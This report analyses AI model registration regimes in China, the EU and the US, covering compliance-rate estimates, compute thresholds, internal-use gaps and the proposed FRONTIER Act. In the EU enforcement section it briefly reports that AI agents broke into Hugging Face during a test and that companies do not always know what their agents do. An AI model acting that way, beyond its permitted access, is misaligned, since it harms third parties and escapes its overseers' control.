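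Fine-tuning can also make it unclear whether a product needs a filing. A company that only writes prompts for a filed model or connects it to company documents normally stays in the lighter registration procedure. If the company retrains the model so substantially that it controls an independent model, it may need a filing. The published rules give no numerical boundary, so the lawyers suggest considering whether the model's weights (its trained parameters) and abilities have changed, who controls it, and who is responsible for its output. Two experts could therefore examine the same registered product and disagree about whether it is missing from the list of filings.

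### Why 14,000 is not the number of unfiled models

At the end of June 2026, China's lists of filings and registrations had 1,586 entries altogether. Nothing in the CAC's July statement supports the conclusion that only about one in ten of the services known to officials had complied. The rate would be that low only if all 14,000 products in the statement were services that needed an entry and lacked one.

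The 14,000 includes products with any of several violations. An app with a valid filing could be counted for failing to label its pictures, the sort of complaint officials had made about ByteDance's products shortly before the campaign. The CAC has not said how many of the 14,000 lacked a filing, how many lacked a registration, and how many had completed the required paperwork but broken another rule.

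The total also counts websites, apps and agents, which are not models. Suppose a company offers one unfiled model through a website and an app, and users of the app create 500 agents with it. Removing all of these products could add 502 to the total, although only one model was missing from the register. If the company had filed its model, the same 502 products could still be removed for their content and counted in the total, even though no model was missing.

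Some of the 14,000 products may have stayed online after their providers corrected the problem. The Global Times, a state newspaper, wrote that the authorities had removed the 14,000 from cyberspace, but the CAC's Chinese statement uses *chuzhi* (处置), "deal with". For the 1,300 product listings, it uses *xiajia* (下架), "take off the shelves".

From the beginning of May to the end of October, the two official lists grew by 802 entries (377 filings and 425 registrations). Even if the campaign had prompted all of these, they would equal less than 6% of the 14,000 products. The lists might have grown more if thousands of the products had been services that only needed to complete the paperwork. Most of the products must have disappeared, been corrected for a problem unrelated to filing, remained without an entry, or never needed one of their own.

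The campaign may still have persuaded some providers to register. Local offices added about 24 registrations a month from January to April and 112 a month in September and October. But a boom in new applications or faster processing would produce the same pattern. Filings doubled from 30 a month to 60 as early as May and June. That was probably too soon for the campaign to be the cause, because a filing usually takes at least two months.

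### Are half of China's models unfiled?

Another way to estimate the gap is to compare the number of filings with the number of models in the country. In early 2026, 魏, a reporter for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, cited official data showing that mainland China had more than 1,500 large AI models, the most in the world. The CAC had approved 748 filings by the end of 2025. The calculation is easy:

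748 / 1,500 ≈ 50%

The two figures count different things, and 魏 doesn't define what counts as a model, so comparing the figures doesn't show that half of China's models are unfiled.

The true compliance rate could be much higher than 50%. The 1,500 models, like the 2024 estimate of 305, may include university models that need no filing and models that companies use only internally. They may also include several versions that share one filing, as DeepSeek's do, and models still waiting for approval.

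It could also be much lower. The 748 filings probably include closed services, and perhaps several adapted copies of one base model. Whoever counted the 1,500 models may have missed small developers, who are also the ones most likely to have skipped filing. A more careful estimate would need three corrections:

compliance = (748 − *d*) / (1,500 − *s* + *u*)

Here *d* is the number of filings that don't represent a separate, live model, *s* is the number of entries among the 1,500 that need no filing of their own, and *u* is the number of models that need a filing but are not among the 1,500. Nobody has published any of these numbers, so the values in the table are invented to show how much they matter.

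| *d* | *s* | *u* | Filed models | Models that need filing | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 748 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 48 | 750 | 0 | 700 | 750 | 93% |
| 248 | 300 | 50 | 500 | 1,250 | 40% |
| 348 | 100 | 600 | 400 | 2,000 | 20% |

If *u* is zero, the errors cancel out only when *s* is about twice *d*. There is no particular reason to expect that.

The choice of date changes the result too. The ratio is 58% with the 868 filings at the end of April 2026 and 83% with the 1,245 at the end of October. This doesn't show that compliance improved by 33 percentage points in ten months, because Chinese developers kept producing models while the 1,500 in the calculation stayed the same. Adding the 435 applications registered by the end of 2025 to the 748 filings would raise the original ratio to 79%, but it would also count some models twice.

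### What would give a real compliance rate

A researcher could start from products instead of models, drawing a random sample from app stores, mini-program directories and lists of websites. She would keep the products that offer generative AI to the Chinese public and fall under the rules, look for a filing or registration number on each, and check it against the official records. If a product showed no number, she would search the records for the provider's name, since the company may have filed the service but forgotten to display the number.

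Suppose that 300 of 400 such products turned out to have a valid entry. The estimated compliance rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.042

This margin covers only random sampling error. The sample would also miss services that companies sell privately to business customers, and the researcher might misjudge which products need an entry. She should report filings and registrations separately, because an unregistered app that calls a filed model leaves a smaller gap in the record than an unfiled model does. Weighting the products by their number of users would also help. If the 100 products without an entry had only 1% of the users, the register would cover nearly everything people used.

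The CAC could publish useful figures without a new survey. It presumably knows why its local offices acted against each of the 14,000 products, so it could report how many lacked a required filing or registration, how many separate providers were responsible, and how many of those providers later completed the procedure. These figures would give a minimum size for the compliance gap, but not a rate, because they would leave out the services that nobody found.

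Huawei may be better able to calculate a rate, at least for its own store, because it reviews both compliant and non-compliant apps. It would need to publish how many generative AI apps it checked and how many of those lacked a required entry. The rate for apps already in the store when the check began would be more informative than the rate for new submissions, because developers who know about the check and have no filing may not submit their apps.

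## The European Union's notification duty for the largest models

The European Union's notification duty applies to models themselves, and only to the largest ones, whereas China requires filings for services that the public can use. Article 51 of the AI Act defines these models, and Article 52 sets out how the European Commission finds out about them. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of them, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. That makes the European register harder to check from outside than the Chinese one.

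### When a company has to notify

The Act's upper tier is part of a wider category, general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to a law firm's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

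The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, shows no change to the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information that demonstrates this.

The second of those dates will usually come first. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example reaches the threshold after

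10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 tokens,

or 28% of its 15 trillion. If training takes 90 days at a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold on day 25, and the two weeks end on day 39. But the developer chose the number of parameters and the amount of data before it started, so it already knew that the total would come to 3.6 × 10^25. Counted from the first day of training, the two weeks end on day 14, with less than a sixth of the work done.

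The Act's reference to a condition that *will be* met would have little purpose if the duty to notify never covered unfinished models. A developer might still argue that an unfinished model is in the research and development phase and so doesn't yet fall under the Act's definition. That argument is stronger for a company with no plans to release its model in Europe. A company that does intend to release there would be wise to notify early.

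A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier. If it accepts them, the model will not appear on the eventual list, but the Commission still knows that it exists. The number of notifications can therefore exceed the number of listed models.

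### Designation by the Commission

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model itself. It can also act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in an annex that the Commission can update. The panel has 60 independent experts, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported its first meeting around the start of August 2026. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, but must give new reasons.

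A model can enter the upper tier either by having high-impact capabilities or by being designated by the Commission, so the Commission can include a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the threshold could still have its model designated.

Designation also allows the Commission to list a model without its developer's cooperation, which could close part of the compliance gap, but officials have to hear about the model first. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission has set up a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. Those companies can report only on models they have been offered, so an employee of the developer may be the only person able to report a model that nobody outside has seen.

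### The list and what outsiders can check

Article 52 requires the Commission to keep its list up to date but sets no deadline for publishing the first version. The Commission must also protect intellectual property and trade secrets when it publishes the list, which might give a company grounds to ask it to leave out details of an unreleased model. It is unclear how many notifications the Commission has received, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate.

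The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, probably already has a working list of providers with systemic-risk models. In August 2026 it sent its first requests for information to providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special obligations. The Office could hardly have sent these without deciding which providers had such models. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

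Outsiders can still check a few things, such as who has signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of demonstrating compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. A signature commits a company to the code, but outsiders can't tell from it which of the company's models the Commission knows about. Meta may also have notified the Commission of its models without signing, since notification is legally required either way.

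Another check is whether a provider has published a summary of its training content, which the Act requires for all general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in its informal talks on compliance. The Office had evidently found these companies without their help, and a register needs this kind of second source. But a summary shows only that the provider regards its model as general-purpose. To find out whether the model belongs in the upper tier, an outsider has to estimate its training compute.

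### Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Its page still showed these numbers in November 2026, although the newest models on it are from about mid-2025. The 33 do not include Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere says had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

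To find candidates, Epoch looked at recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reviewed seven companies with large amounts of hardware exhaustively and other developers more briefly. The quality of the estimates varies:

| Epoch's confidence | Models | Usual basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Parameters and training data, or hardware and training time |
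| Low precision | 14 | Benchmark scores, cost or partial hardware details |
| Speculative | 10 | Related models and the developer's resources |

Only nine of the 33 estimates are in the best category. Where a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute corresponds to the other model's score. Epoch uses the median of these estimates.

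Epoch tested the method on models whose true compute it knew, leaving each one out of the data in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. The list includes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, derived from its scores. An error by a factor of 2.2 in either direction gives a range from 7.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25, so this estimate alone cannot establish whether the model exceeds the threshold.

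The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation when they answer and may score higher than expected from their training compute. Epoch includes o1 because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware. For video generators, Epoch compares the quality of their output. Meta's Movie Gen used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and users preferred the results of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, whose developers also had more hardware.

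Even if Epoch's count were perfect, it would differ from the Commission's list. Epoch counts models worldwide, including Llama 4 Behemoth, which it describes as still in training. It also counts GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o separately, although a regulator might treat some releases in a family as one model. If the Commission published a list of 25 models, the eight missing from it might be unavailable in Europe, versions of listed models, successfully contested, or below the threshold. Providers might also have failed to notify the Commission of some, but comparing the totals wouldn't show which.

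The count is almost certainly too low for the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In May 2025, it projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the first projection is right, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will soon be about the same as the number the page lists above the European threshold. A researcher could extract a more recent count from the database *Data on AI Models* (2025), which Epoch updates daily. That count would still omit models whose developers disclose too little for any estimate. Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, which suggests that there are several such models.

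### New versions and other firms' modifications

Epoch counts Llama 3.1 405B once and leaves out its many fine-tuned variants. One reason it gives is that European discussions pointed towards covering a fine-tuned model separately only if the fine-tuning significantly changed the original model's risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a section on the life cycle of a model. According to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the guidelines offer indicative numerical and qualitative criteria for deciding when a modification results in a new model, but no complete method. Technology's Legal Edge reports that smaller or more efficient variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose models, so a developer cannot avoid the rules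 for such models by shrinking its model.

Total training compute is not enough to determine who should notify the Commission. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model with another 10^22 operations. The total is still about 3.6 × 10^25, far above the threshold, but nearly all of it comes from the original developer. Thousands of small firms might have to notify if every such adaptation counted as a new model. But if no adaptation counted, a company could retrain a model heavily, perhaps removing its safeguards, and the only entry would be for the original.

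The same problem arises when the original developer releases a new version. If the Commission regards it as the same model, the developer need not notify it again. A list of model names would then not show the new version, the same detail gap that hides DeepSeek's versions in China. The code of practice partly makes up for this. As Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, signatories must describe the versions on the market or in use, including differences in their safeguards. They must also outline their plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office may therefore know about versions that a public list would not show, at least for signatories.

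### Models used only inside the company

The largest gap in scope concerns models that developers use internally but never release. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems (the usable products around models, including their interfaces, tools and permissions). For general-purpose models, it mentions only "placing on the market". Lawyers disagree about whether this difference in wording excludes internal models from the Act.

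On the narrow reading, a company that gives an unreleased model to its own engineers has nothing to notify, because it has not placed the model on the market, though it may have put a system into service. The exception for research before release in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this reading. So does Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which the obligations begin once a model is on the market. Under the same recital, they do not apply to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes", provided these processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

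Pistillo sets out two arguments for a broader reading. One is that making a model available for use in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market, even if the only user is the company itself. The Commission's guidelines lend this some support, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes, presumably ones outside the exemption in Recital 97. Pistillo doubts this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

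He finds the other argument more persuasive. It has three steps:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union.
2. To be useful, an internal model normally has to be part of a system, such as a coding assistant with access to the company's files.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

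A model can therefore be on the market in the legal sense even if no customer has ever used it. Pistillo adds that excluding such models would be odd, because the Act would then cover the internal system but not the model inside it.

Where people use the model then matters a great deal:

| Situation | Narrow reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| The developer only trains and tests the model | Outside | Probably outside |
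| Staff in a European office use an assistant built on it | Outside | Covered, unless a research exception applies |
| Staff abroad use it and send the results to Europe | Outside | Possibly covered |
| Staff abroad use it and no results reach Europe | Outside | Outside |

The third case is uncertain because the Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but that provision does not mention models. A developer in California could try to avoid the question by denying its European staff access to the model and its results.

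The research exceptions may matter even more. One excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If engineers use a model to write code and lawyers use it to draft contracts, research is not its sole purpose. The exception more plausibly covers a model that is used only to help design its successor. Yet the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so the exception may best fit the models that the Commission has most reason to want to be notified about.

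The broader reading seems to explain the text better, because Recital 97 states explicitly that integration can place a model on the market. But this reading depends on a recital, which helps to interpret the law but does not create duties by itself. The same recital also contains the exemption for internal processes, so a court might well decide either way.

The Commission has addressed only part of the question. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A Commission official later said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, suggests that this interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission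 and the companies. The interpretation does not address routine internal use, and the duty would begin late for a register, only after the model had caused an incident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission depended largely on providers to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its restricted Mythos model without obtaining access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission knew that both models existed, but it could not yet use the Act's enforcement powers to inspect them.

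Those powers took effect on August 2. The Commission can request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps, and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For any company with turnover above €500 million, 3% is the larger amount.

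The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler and on August 29 according to Mondaq. One set went to the companies without training-data summaries. The other covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models were among them.

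These companies may not have had to reply. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. It is less clear whether the same applies to general-purpose models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

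OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their first incidents during testing before these became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In the latest known step, on November 6, the AI Office still sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

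The question about models could also help complete the register, since an incident report may be the first official record of an unreleased model. Officials were still analysing the answers to the August requests when Virkkunen spoke. She said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

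## American state registers and the federal government's voluntary approach

New York's law leaves less room for the dispute European lawyers are having over internal models. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must register if it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if it never releases the model. But the entry has to identify only the company, not its models. The federal government has no register, and companies currently cooperate with it voluntarily. A bill in Congress would create a national register, but it could also override New York's.

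### Who has to register in New York

The register is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that its duties were broad and not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version, which follows California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

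Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains the duty to register. It requires large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million, to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state. The full Act, also from the New York State Senate, treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model, if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

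Suppose a company with enough revenue starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations that will take 100 days at a steady pace. The model passes the threshold on day 50, but the company is a frontier developer from the first day. It may not develop the model without a statement on file, so it has to register by the day training starts. The company could object that the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and that an unfinished model isn't one yet. But that reading would leave the words about starting a run with almost no effect.

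Outsiders cannot easily check an early trigger that depends on what a company intends. The company could say that it had planned a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations and extended it when the results looked good, and only its internal plans would show otherwise.

The connection to New York is easier to establish. The National Law Review points out that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the Act applies. A developer with engineers in Manhattan is developing its model partly in New York. One that offers a chatbot to New Yorkers is presumably operating its model there, even if the computers are in Texas.

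### What an entry shows

The disclosure statement must give the developer's name and any other names it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contact people. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or who owned that much in the past five years. If the developer or its parent trades on a stock exchange, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so the list will be empty for many such companies.

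A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. The sale of a model therefore requires an update, even though the statement never had to mention the model. A developer could train several new frontier models between renewals without updating its statement, because its name, offices, owners and contacts would stay the same.

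This gap in detail is wider than China's, where DeepSeek at least has an entry for its family of models. If ten large developers were behind the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, New York's list would contain only the ten developers' names. The state might be able to narrow the gap without new legislation, since section 1428 also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" in charge, which could include a list of models.

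The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statute excludes only contact details from this list, but it is unclear whether owners and addresses will be included.

To learn about the models, readers have to consult the transparency reports that developers publish on their websites at deployment. Each report gives the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These items do not include the model's size or training compute.

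Each large developer explains in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Two companies could therefore make similar changes to their models, and only one would have to report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so testers can use a model for months before a report is due.

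### Penalties and the office that enforces them

A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. At the revenue line, a full year of this costs

365 × $1,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.073% of revenue.

For a company with $50 billion in revenue it is 0.0007%.

Registering may cost a company more than the fine for not registering. Large developers have to share the cost of running the register and enforcing the rest of the Act. The state budget includes $10.4 million for implementation, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. If eight companies shared that amount equally, each would owe $1.3 million, more than three times a year's fines. A company that didn't register would save money only if officials never noticed it, because otherwise it would owe its share as well as the fine.

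Larger penalties might also apply. If a large developer fails to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement is arguably one of these documents. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the state may act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to give details.

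The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul appointed in September 2026 to direct work on the Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that existing department staff were already working on the Act and that more hires would follow. On November 17 the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit. Infobae reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. These reviews may improve the frameworks, but finding companies that never published one requires separate work.

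The registration portal is open, but no list of filers appears to be public as of early December 2026. The duty to publish one takes effect with the rest of the Act on January 1.

Once New York's list is out, outsiders will be able to check it against the safety frameworks that California's law has required large developers to publish since January 2026. The Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Nearly all the companies that publish frameworks will have some connection to New York, so any missing from its list would deserve an explanation. The comparison would not find a company that ignored both laws.

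### Developers outside the register

Companies below the revenue threshold don't have to register, however capable their models are. They must still report serious incidents, and they must publish the basic transparency report when they deploy a frontier model. They don't have to publish that report if they use the model only internally. A research company with billions of dollars from investors and no products to sell could train one of the strongest models in the world without registering.

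The revenue test also takes effect late. Suppose a start-up takes in $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. It becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, when it may have been running a frontier model for over a year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from escaping the test by splitting its revenue between subsidiaries, but affiliates are only companies under common control. A laboratory in which a large technology company holds a minority stake is therefore judged on its own revenue.

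The compute threshold excludes more models than the revenue line does. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens by its developer's own account, which comes to about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a thirtieth of New York's threshold. Later versions may have used more, but a developer can evidently build a widely used model without coming near 10^26. The Act also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and the state's own Empire AI consortium.

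New York would struggle to enforce the law against some of the companies it covers. If a foreign company with enough revenue publishes the weights of a frontier model, a firm in Brooklyn can download and run it. The Brooklyn firm isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. The law does cover the foreign company, which developed the model and made it available to New Yorkers, but that company may have no office or assets in the state for the attorney general to pursue. Such companies are probably the most likely to be missing from the register without penalty.

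### Internal use, and the laws of California and Illinois

New York will receive its most useful information about unreleased models confidentially. Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. DIGIT's guidance makes summaries due 30 days after the quarter ends, so those for the first quarter of 2027 will be due by April 30 unless a company agrees on another schedule with the office.

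The statute doesn't require these summaries to list a company's internal models, and it exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. It requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that has assessed nothing might claim it has nothing to send. That would be risky, because its published framework must explain how it assesses the dangers of internal use, and the attorney general can penalise a large developer for not following its framework.

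California introduced the same arrangement a year earlier with SB 53. Large developers must send confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also publish reports on their models at release, and New York's requirements for these reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't create a register of developers, so the public has no official list for checking which developers have reported.

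New York's office may pass the summaries it receives to other government bodies. If its officials compared them with California's, they might notice a model that a company had mentioned in one state but not the other. Such omissions would probably be accidental, since the same lawyers will usually write both documents.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds another kind of check by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. To examine whether a company's safety procedures cover its models, an auditor first has to find out which models it has, and could find one that the company left out of its reports. This makes audits better than disclosure statements at exposing the detail gap, but they don't help with companies that claim the law doesn't apply to them, because those companies won't hire an auditor.

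### The federal duty of 2023 and its repeal

The federal government required companies to report on their models before any of these state laws existed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report planned and ongoing training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights.

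The order also applied to computing clusters, groups of connected machines in a single data centre. Their owners had to report any cluster with fast enough internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training, it would take about 29 days. The duty therefore gave officials a second list to compare with the first. If a company had reported a cluster of this size but no model, officials could ask what the company was using it for.

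In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have notified the department of any qualifying work that was under way or that they planned to start within six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final.

This was a stronger design than New York's register for finding unreleased models. It covered future training runs, had no revenue threshold, and applied nationwide. But it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence, and the next president could end the requirement by signing an order. The companies' reports were confidential, so the public never had a list it could keep if the reporting ended.

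### The voluntary approach since then

The Trump administration has mostly opposed mandatory rules for AI developers. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

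The government still learns about some models before their release. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that by June the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That month's executive order went further by requesting voluntary early access to certain models. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes this period as a reversal by the executive branch, back towards evaluation before release.

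In September 2026 the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as NDTV Profit reported that month in *'Robust Internal Control'*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments would put a model on an official list. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the European code of practice, are not among the accord's signatories.

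Officials can learn more about a model from early access than from any form, because they can test the model itself. In that respect the voluntary approach may be better than New York's register, whose entries contain nothing about capabilities. A handful of companies train most of the strongest American models, so their voluntary cooperation could cover much of what the government worries about.

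The federal government's voluntary approach, however, cannot ensure a complete register. Companies that don't take part break no rule, so there is no compliance gap to measure, and the scope gap could include every model. Some companies may also hesitate to volunteer their next model after the export controls on Anthropic's models.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would restore a federal duty by statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It developed from a 269-page draft they had released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

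A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would keep a public registry of developers, like New York's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says large frontier developers would register, undergo an annual audit, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

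The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but changes the test for a large developer. The June draft used New York's test of $500 million in annual revenue. Under the bill, a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. The table compares the two tests for four imaginary companies that have each trained a frontier model and have a connection to New York.

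| Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | New York | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $2 billion | Registers | Registers |
| $100 million | $2 billion | Exempt | Registers |
| $600 million | $300 million | Registers | Exempt |
| None, in any year | $5 billion | Exempt | Exempt |

Spending is a better test than revenue of who can train a frontier model, because revenue mainly reflects who has found customers. The second company is a fast-growing start-up of the kind that New York's register misses. But the federal bill requires companies to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so the company in the last row, a well-funded laboratory without products, would stay off the federal list as well.

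The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. When she reviews them, she must take advances in algorithms into account, although such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The LessWrong essay *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out this restriction, and also criticizes the bill for doing too little to set up the office that would have to run the scheme.

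The bill could narrow the detail gap by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to set criteria for when a modified model needs a new transparency report, a question New York leaves to each developer. However, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. A company that retrained a model and offered it through the same website might argue that its deployment had not changed.

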